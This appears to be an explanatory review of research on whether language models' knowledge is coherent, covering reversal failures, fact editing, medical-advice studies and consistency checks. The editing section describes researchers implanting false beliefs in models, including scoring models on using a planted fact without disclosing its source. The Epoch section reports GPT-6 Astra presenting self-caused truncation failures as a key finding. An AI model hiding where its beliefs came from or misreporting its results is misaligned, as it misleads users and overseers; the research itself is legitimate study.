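When a model miscalculates a force, an ordinary test can't show whether it never learned Newton's law or failed to apply it. To tell the two apart, researchers train models on invented facts, which lets the researchers know exactly what each model has read about them. Models in these experiments often repeat a fact perfectly but fail when asked for it in reverse or when a question requires one more step of reasoning. Many of the failures involving an extra step disappear when the model first writes out the stored fact. Later work suggests that even strong models store many facts that they can't always recall.

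### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. The researchers trained small transformers on everyone's biography, then on questions and answers about some of the people. They tested the models with the same kinds of questions about the other people, who had appeared in training only in biographies.

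This worked only when the biographies were varied. Models correctly answered only 9.7% of simple questions about the test group with one biography per person, but more than 96% with five per person, written in different words and with the sentences shuffled.

The first task, retrieval, required the model to repeat part of what it had read. A model could give Anya's full birth date and still fail to give the year alone, because it had learned "1996" as what follows "October 2". If every biography named the company before its city, models did well when asked for the company and then the city, but much worse when asked for the city first. Shuffling the sentences in the biographies fixed this problem with order.

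Classification and comparison add one step to retrieval. A model might have to decide whether Anya was born in an even month, or in a later month than someone else. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave each of 100 majors an invented "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked similar questions about the scores. In some tests the model answered directly, and in others it first wrote down the stored fact, such as "October". The table shows accuracy after training on questions about 10,000 or 50,000 people.

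| Question | Chance | Direct answer (10,000) | Direct answer (50,000) | Fact written first (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50% | 76% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54% | 65% | 86% | 99% |
| What remains when the major's luckiness is divided by 5? | 20% | 24% | 32% | 99% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 51% | 53% | 54% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1% | 1% | 1% | 98% |

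Accuracy on the even-month question eventually reached 95%, so Allen-Zhu and Li go too far in describing those direct answers as failures. But a model that could freely use the stored month should not need thousands of examples to sort only twelve months. For majors, direct comparisons barely beat chance even after 2.5 million examples in a larger experiment. Practice with written steps did little to improve direct answers.

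Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in GPT-4 in 2023. It gave the correct birth dates for 99% of about 4,800 people with Wikipedia biographies, but was right only 50.7% of the time when it had to say immediately whether the birth month was even. It compared two people's birth dates correctly for 82% of all pairs, but for only 52% of pairs in which both people were born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that the training data contained fewer examples for those years. Another possible reason is that dates within one decade are closer together, so comparing them requires more precise knowledge.

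In a short version of their paper for the ICLR conference, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B still failed the same example questions in October 2024, as did Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 later. A few examples can't show how often such models fail. Also, models that reason before they answer can write the fact down before using it.

The fourth task, inverse search, was to name a person from facts about them. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question listed all six facts about Anya and asked only for her first name. It improved only when the training biographies gave some of the facts before the name.

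GPT-4 also had trouble working backward. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. People would find this hard too, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on common four-character Chinese idioms with one character missing. It supplied the last character 90.6% of the time and the first 17.6% of the time. They describe this task as easy for many Chinese high school graduates but report no human scores.

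Given a Bible verse, GPT-4 could find the one before it by recalling the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts online often have numbers both before and after each verse, an index that most documents lack.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, published the same month, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the same failure in existing models given further training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 people, and always after it for another 30. Facts about a third set of 30 appeared in both orders, to teach the model that such facts can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 wordings.

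| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For facts learned with the name before the description, the model didn't treat the correct name as more likely than a random one when given the description. So it hadn't learned even a weak version of the reverse fact that a better prompt might bring out.

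Berglund and colleagues then asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. Many texts about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but few start with her. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

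Not every sentence with "is" can be reversed, since a robin is a bird but a bird is not necessarily a robin. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse in terms of a relation and its proper inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of".

Berglund and colleagues suggest a mechanism. Training a model on "A is B" makes B more likely after A. This may store information about B with the model's representation of A, but that step doesn't train the model to predict A when it later sees B. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backward, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in models.

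A model such as GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", so the models do not lack the logic. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models drew logical conclusions much better from facts in the prompt than from facts learned by fine-tuning, though the prompt's advantage was smaller for reversals of nonsense words. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers first had a model draw conclusions from the facts in its prompt, then added those conclusions to the training data.

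### Fixing the reversal curse

Training on reversed text is the most direct remedy. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of compute.

Another remedy is to hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) did this with Gemma 3 4B by putting a copy with gaps before each full sentence. The model's accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities rose from near zero to 45%. BERT-Large, an older model designed to fill gaps using the words on both sides, reached 86%.

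But the models had to practice predicting the name. When the researchers never hid it, accuracy fell to 0%. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse looked about as different as two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that training added the reverse as a second entry instead of creating one fact that works both ways. They tested only for simple (linear) links between a fact and its reverse, so a more complicated link could exist.

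Two entries for the same fact serve a user as well as one, provided they agree. But a developer who corrects one entry may leave the other unchanged, and the model's answers would then conflict.

### Combining two facts

Many questions depend on two stored facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, also used invented people. Their models were 97% accurate on single facts, such as who someone's closest friend was or when that friend was born, but failed when asked directly for the birth date of the person's closest friend.

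Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the training data. This helped models answer new questions about the people in the added examples, but never about people whose facts had appeared only separately, so the models had not learned a general skill of combining facts. Models can also fail after the first step has succeeded. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which a model internally retrieved the linking fact, here the friend's name, but often didn't use it later in its calculation.

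Putting both facts in the prompt may not be enough either if the model has to answer immediately. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three others were born in the same years, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year.

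Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had no post-training and answered without writing out intermediate steps. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may learn the skill. A reasoning model could write down that Ann was born in 1987 and continue from there.

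### Who was the director?

Some questions require a model only to identify who did what in a sentence it has memorized. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, invented 500 facts such as "Film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake". They trained ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on ten descriptions of each fact. They then had the models complete sentences with the right name. One sentence needed the name of the director who had pitched the movie to Helen and Blake.

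The models reproduced 76% to 87% of the memorized text exactly but gave exactly the right name for only 10% to 24% of the roles. Some of the errors may have come from the unfamiliar format, because the models often added irrelevant words. When Ma and colleagues included 30% of the role questions in the training data, exact matches on the rest rose to between 16% and 31%.

Ma and colleagues argue that the reversal curse can't explain this, because the ten descriptions didn't follow a fixed order. But they split each training sentence at its first verb and trained the model to produce only the second part. In the example, "Film director Paxton presented" was the prompt, so that sentence didn't train the model to produce "Paxton". Coda-Forno and colleagues found 0% accuracy when models weren't trained to predict the name. Other descriptions may have put Paxton after the verb, so the split probably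 explains only some of the failures. Separate scores for names before and after the verb would show how many.

Ma and colleagues also trained probes to tell from the models' internal activity whether a role and a name belonged together, and the probes did poorly. The main probe added a score for the role word to a score for the name, so it could learn which words often appeared in correct pairs but had no direct way to check whether a particular pair matched. They report that more flexible probes supported the same conclusion. Asking the questions with the original sentence in the prompt would also help, since a model that succeeded there would understand the roles and be failing only to recall them from memory.

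### When one fact changes, do others follow?

Developers sometimes need to correct a fact without retraining the model. Editing methods do this by changing selected numbers inside the model so that it gives a new answer. If the model's knowledge is coherent, its answers to related questions should change too. For example, if an edit changes which team Lionel Messi plays for, the model may also need to change its answer about which league he plays in.

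*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test whether a stored fact can be used in new ways. One edit gave the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Each edit came with questions based on up to six tests.

| What the test checks | Example | Correct result after the edit |
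|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's siblings | Include Prince |
| Facts about the new brother | Professions of Prince's siblings | Include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to Prince | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Include Carminowe |
| Other names | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Include Carminowe |
| Other correct answers | Prince's sister Tyka Nelson | Still his sister |
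| Unrelated facts | Prince's mother | Unchanged |

Three editing methods, tested on five models, usually changed the chosen fact but did badly on most of the tests. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without editing the model, gave the best results, though these were still far from perfect.

The editing methods may not be the only cause. The first test is a reversal, and the second and third require the model to combine two facts. Unedited models also have trouble with both tasks.

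Some consequences of a false fact are also unclear. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues, who taught a model that cakes should be baked at 450°F, avoided this problem by describing a world in which each false fact was true. They compared three ways of implanting such facts: a persuasive prompt, direct editing of the model, and training on tens of thousands of invented documents.

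Direct editing did poorly throughout. Both prompting and training on documents led the model to use a false fact in related tasks, but prompted models often gave it up when another model argued against it. Models trained on documents usually defended it, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. Probes could still distinguish most of the implanted facts from true ones. The exceptions were mainly plausible claims about recent events.

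These results show that training can make a model apply a false fact widely, but they don't show that the model worked out the consequences itself. The invented world included some of those consequences, and the training documents may have stated them outright. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents were a main reason the model applied the facts so widely. This fits the other experiments, in which models used facts flexibly when training had presented them in many ways.

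Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by a label stating its fact. They put new false facts in the label and checked whether the model treated them as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% before this training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

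An answer counted as a success only if it used the fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. The original model's answers often used the false fact but identified the prompt as its source, so part of the increase reflects a change in what the model disclosed. The trained model also abandoned its new facts more easily under pressure than models trained on one fact each.

### Stored, but out of reach

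When a model gets a fact wrong, it may not have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it from that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it, two in each direction.

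GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The strongest models still failed to recall roughly 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning, and 11% or 12% with reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it could directly recall only 63% of the stored facts from the rarely visited pages, compared with 85% from the popular ones.

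The definitions make some of this gap inevitable, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four for only 72% of the facts. The original passage, typically about 100 words long, may also contain clues that help a model guess. Neither effect explains why recall was so much worse for obscure facts, unless the passages about them were easier to guess from.

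The reversal curse still affected these models, though much less than in the 2023 experiments. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. The difference disappeared when the models chose from four options. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had stored the link in both directions. But a list of options also lets a model answer a reversed question by recalling the fact in its original direction. A model asked which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club can look at "Oasis" in the list and recall where Oasis first played.

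Reasoning may help in a similar way, by letting a model think of possible answers and check each one. Reasoning cut GPT-5's gap between the two directions from nine points to two. Across models designed to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. For facts they hadn't stored, the figure was 5% to 20%, and some of those successes may have been guesses or deductions from other facts.

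Written-out reasoning therefore mainly helps when a model has stored a fact but can't access it directly. It works best when the model can easily state the fact and then take another step, as with Anya's birth month. It is less reliable when the model must produce a name from a description, because the model needs some way to find candidate names.

A search tool can supply facts that the model never stored. It should also help with reversed questions, since a search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can find a page about Tom Cruise, and models are good at reversing a statement in their prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend retrieving documents for this reason, but neither they nor Calderon and colleagues tested it. A model would still have to recognize that it needs to search and combine what it finds, and combining may require writing out the steps.

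Reasoning does much less to correct a false fact that the model has stored and can easily recall. Slocum and colleagues prompted a Qwen3-32B model with implanted false facts to think critically about its answers and look for contradictions, with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. More reasoning did not consistently weaken the model's false beliefs. In one answer, it wrote that the usual advice is to bake a cake at 350°F, but still chose 450°F.

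## What happens when models leave the test

A model may recall a fact and still fail to use it when a problem requires it. Outside tests, problems also tend to come from people, who may describe them badly or ignore the answers. In a randomized study of medical advice, chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time when researchers gave them the whole case, but people who consulted the same chatbots named one only about a third of the time. Tests on office work in late 2026 found that two models with similar benchmark scores could differ widely in the quality of their work. Neither result shows how much of the shortfall comes from incoherent knowledge, because missing information, longer tasks and the people involved can also lower performance.

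### Chatbots and medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used ten scenarios in which someone with symptoms has to choose one of five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right option for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

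The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3, and a third Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing an option and naming the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses in total.

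The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same two questions directly, without a user. The table compares those results with the models' responses to users.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one while talking to a user | Chose the right option, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

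In their final answers, every group of chatbot users named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right option less than 44.2% of the time. The control group, who used their usual sources, chose the right option about as often but did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high.

### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the three models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but in only 69% when a user described the symptoms. Users identified one in under 35% of their own answers. Of the roughly 60 percentage points lost, about 26 were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and the rest were lost between the conversation and the user's answer.

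Missing information could explain much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out something the model needed. Users mentioned more symptoms later in seven of these conversations, but never did in the other nine, or 30% of the sample. Thirty conversations are too few for a precise estimate, and some of this loss also comes from the model's failure to ask questions. Doctors ask about symptoms that patients don't know are important, and a good medical chatbot would have to do the same.

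The models also contributed to the second loss. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they chose little better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. The scoring also widened the gap, because an answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, which favored longer lists.

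Some of the errors came from the models alone. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two other users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The difference looks like the sensitivity to wording that other researchers have measured with reworded test questions, although random sampling could also have produced it.

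The users had less effect on the choice of what to do. Someone who pasted the whole scenario into the chat and followed the advice would still have chosen wrongly 44% of the time, compared with 57% for participants overall.

### Could another test have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

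In the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. It received the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with 95% for the models alone. Dividing the task between a patient and an adviser therefore seems to lose a lot of information, even when the patient is a language model that has read the whole case. Real people scored at least roughly 26 points lower than the simulated patients. The simulated patients chose the right option 57% of the time, about as often as the models did alone.

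The simulations didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult. The simulated and real scores for naming conditions showed no relationship. But each comparison had only ten scenarios per model, and some conditions had as few as six exam questions, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. The evidence for a gap between the average scores is much stronger.

The participants imagined having symptoms, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or take the advice more seriously. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using those models will do better too.

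### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested much newer models on the kind of work its employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, from October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data center research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

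*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the other models, with work that met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would also apply to an employee's work. At that level, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If asked whether a cut-off answer shows a lack of ability, it would probably have said no, which would make this a case of explaining a concept correctly and then misapplying it. But Epoch didn't ask, so the mistake could also have been an oversight in a long task.

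*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round from November. Claude Fable 5.2 had just scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) calls this a record. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it on the index but averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

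A 17-point gap can fall within the margin of error when there are few tasks. Suppose there were 11, as in October, and the difference between the two models typically varied by 30 points from task to task. The margin of error on the average difference would be about 18 points. The ranking also depends on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

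No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now uses AI for part of that work. The standard is also strict, because a report can be sent back for a single serious flaw.

Models are improving at work that people judge by its quality. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, such as product animations and floor plans, on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark came out. Some of this gain came from better software around the model.

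The remaining failures may also differ in kind from earlier ones. After using Fable 5.2 before its release, the business professor Ethan Mollick concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, but that it still fell well behind people in important areas. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits Epoch's finding that models did worst on tasks that required judgment.

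### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

Models have also succeeded at open-ended work far harder than any test. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Test results had not led people to expect this. A group of skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

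The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. This kind of checking makes an unreliable model far more useful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid argument for some step. In 500 independent attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, a user would have 500 arguments, about five of them valid, and no easy way to tell which ones were valid.

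A checker can reject a bad idea but can't supply a good one, so the proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability. It is much weaker evidence of how often Claude is right when nobody can check. The proof also took repeated effort. Anthropic had reported an earlier attempt in which an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The successful attempt became famous, but someone who asks a model for help with a lease gets a typical answer rather than the best of many attempts.

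All the steps of a valid proof can be true together, so the finished text is coherent in the sense used here. But Lean enforced that coherence only in the text. Claude could still give conflicting answers about the same mathematics in two separate conversations, and you couldn't tell from the proof. Claude also didn't work alone. Alpöge's remark that it "far outpaced me near the finish line" implies that an expert was guiding it before then.

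Mathematicians don't yet know what ideas the proof contains. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who trusts the computer's check of the proof but says he still has to work to understand the argument. If the argument rests on a few new concepts that Claude applied throughout, that would be better evidence of coherent knowledge than the computer's check alone.

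Williams raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. One result from machine learning research supports this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models could measure their results, so a measurable goal is not always enough. But a training experiment is slow and expensive, and unlike Lean, it doesn't show which step of the reasoning was wrong. The test also covered only one technique.

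### Finding the cause of a drop

Incoherent knowledge is only one possible reason that a model does worse in use than on a test. Checking for each possible cause requires a different comparison.

| Possible cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The model memorized the test questions | Scores on published and newly written questions |
| The model lacks context | The same task with and without the missing information |
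| The task is longer | The whole task and its parts, with errors corrected between them |
| People leave things out or ignore advice | The model's and the user's final answers, after the same conversation |
| The software limits the model | The same task with different tools and time limits |
| The model's knowledge is incoherent | Cases with equal accuracy but different coherence |

Most real comparisons change several of these at once. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines three benchmarks designed to resemble paid work. In all three, a model gets a single set of instructions and delivers a finished product, and it can't ask the client what they meant. The tasks also leave out a company's policies and strategy. A model that did well could therefore still struggle in an office because it didn't know things that employees there know.

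Task length alone can't explain the differences between the three. In February 2026, the best model scored 74% on GDPval, whose tasks take people about seven hours, but 30% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks take about two. The APEX-Agents tasks were deliberately made hard for models, and the relevant files are hidden among many irrelevant ones. The scoring also differs, since GDPval scores measure how often judges prefer the model's work to a professional's or call it a tie, while APEX-Agents scores depend on whether the work contains specific facts.

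The software available to a model can seriously limit what it can do. Early tests on the Remote Labor Index gave models one hour and few preinstalled programs for projects that took freelancers an average of 29 hours. Some programs that professionals use for this work, including Photoshop, didn't run on the system. Failures under those conditions are weak evidence about whether a model's knowledge is coherent.

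In the medical study, researchers could separate the causes of error by rerunning the conversations. They could first add the missing symptoms to each user's messages without otherwise changing the wording. Any improvement would show the effect of missing information. They could then have the model choose the final answer from the same conversation, which would show how many errors came from users choosing badly. The remaining errors would come from the model, though not necessarily from incoherence.

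### A test of coherence itself

To isolate incoherence, researchers would have to hold accuracy constant. They could start with medical conditions for which a model answers the exam questions correctly, then ask it related questions about each one. For example, the model might give inconsistent answers about a sudden, severe headache: that it can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, that such bleeding is an emergency, and that someone with the headache should rest.

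The researchers would then give the model new cases of similar length, with complete information and no user. If it handled 90% of cases correctly for conditions where its answers fit together and 60% for the others, coherence would predict performance where the exam score did not. Because the comparison is within one model, differences in general ability between models could not explain the gap.

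Such a result wouldn't prove that incoherence causes failures, because a difficult condition could produce both. Stronger evidence would come from training two copies of a model until they had equal exam scores but different coherence, then testing both on the same cases. The taxi experiments came close, but the model that handled detours best had also trained on more varied routes, so its better map was not the only difference.

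Neither Bean and colleagues nor Epoch measured coherence, so their results can't show whether it predicts success in use. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured something closer to it, a model's self-consistency on each medical concept, and found no link within a model between self-consistency on a concept and errors on it. But a model's agreement with its own examples doesn't show that its beliefs about symptoms, dangers and treatment fit together. They also counted repetitions of known errors, not mistakes in advice to patients.

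## Using consistency to decide which answers to trust

No one has yet shown that coherent knowledge predicts success in real use, but people still have to decide whether to trust answers they can't check. They can ask again in a different way and see whether the answer stays the same. In tests on 16 models, answers that stayed the same were more often right, but consistency was a strong signal for simple arithmetic and nearly useless for high-school statistics. A contradiction is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one answer is wrong, whereas a model can repeat a false answer consistently.

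### Adding a neutral sentence

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) call their version of this test Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3, in *Is This Your Final Answer?* They precede a question with a sentence that is on the same topic but gives no hint of the answer. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sample 30 answers to the original question and 30 more with various sentences in front, then compare how often each answer appears in the two sets.

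For short answers, the score is, apart from a small correction for sample size,

C3 = 1 − ½ × Σ(p − q)²

where p is an answer's share of the first set, q is its share of the second, and the sum covers every answer that appeared. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20% of the time, and the added sentences change this to 50% each. The score is 1 − ½ × (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.91. A model that switched completely from one answer to the other would score 0.

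Wu and colleagues judged the scores by AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher score than one it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the score and the model's actual accuracy on questions with similar scores, so lower is better. The table compares C3 with plain resampling, which measures how often answers to an unchanged prompt agree. The figures are averages over 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

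| Task | AUROC, resampling | AUROC, C3 | Calibration error, resampling | Calibration error, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic stories | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.142 | 0.072 |
| Biographies | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.225 | 0.160 |
| Short programs | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.131 | 0.110 |
| Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.823 | 0.393 | 0.166 |
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.722 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.382 | 0.338 |

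Rewording the question had a slightly lower AUROC than plain resampling on all six tasks, perhaps because the rewordings sometimes changed its meaning. Asking the models how confident they were barely helped, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54.

The added sentence improves only modestly on plain resampling, and not for every model. On the short factual questions, resampling had the higher AUROC for five of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models. Random text from the web worked nearly as well as the tailored sentences on this task (0.801 compared with 0.823), so most of the signal seems to come from asking many times rather than from the choice of sentence.

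Another weakness of the formula is that it would give a score of 1 to a model that answers Paris half the time and Lyon half the time, with or without the extra sentence. This is hard to reconcile with the published results for short factual questions. The models got most of those questions wrong, so the scores must have averaged below about 0.4 to match their accuracy as closely as Wu and colleagues report. The formula gives scores that low only if the added sentences move most of the responses from one particular answer to another. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the chance that a random answer from one set matches a random answer from the other. It gives scattered guesses a low score and worked about as well.

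C3's average AUROC on statistics questions was poor, but results varied widely between models. It was 0.793 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.753 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.521 for GPT-4.1-mini. The average was poor partly because the models gave stable wrong answers to a sizable group of these questions.

Wu and colleagues compared 26 models by release date, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and found that newer models tended to have higher C3 scores. They concluded that models are becoming more credible. But the comparison used the statistics questions, where the score barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The higher scores show that newer models' answers are more stable, which is not enough to show that the models deserve more trust.

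### Errors that pass every repeat

This kind of test can't distinguish a wrong answer that a model always repeats from a right one. *Too Consistent to Detect* measured how well variation between samples reveals errors in four models from 2024. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that changed from sample to sample, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for errors that stayed the same. The second result is almost true by definition, because there is no variation to detect when all the samples agree.

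More worryingly, larger Qwen and Llama models made about as many repeated errors on science questions as smaller ones, or slightly more, though they made far fewer errors that varied. Repeated errors were therefore a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

A second model can catch some of the wrong answers that a model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Llama is larger and may simply be more accurate, so a weaker second model might help less. When two models disagree, the user also has to find out which one is right.

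Post-training can make answers more stable too. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked models each question ten times and grouped similar answers. The pre-trained version of Qwen3-14B gave only one kind of answer to 1.0% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the post-trained version. In a larger test on the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, 40% received only one kind of answer, and for that 40%, resampling could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs, so part of the difference between the two versions may reflect phrasing. The effect also depended heavily on how developers had trained the model, and one post-trained Llama model gave only one kind of answer to just 0.5% of questions.

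### Checks for questions with no known answer

Contradictions can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer, as with the number of stars in the Milky Way. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built checks for such contradictions in chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, but in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after the move it had recommended. A beginner could see that something was wrong without knowing which rating was correct.

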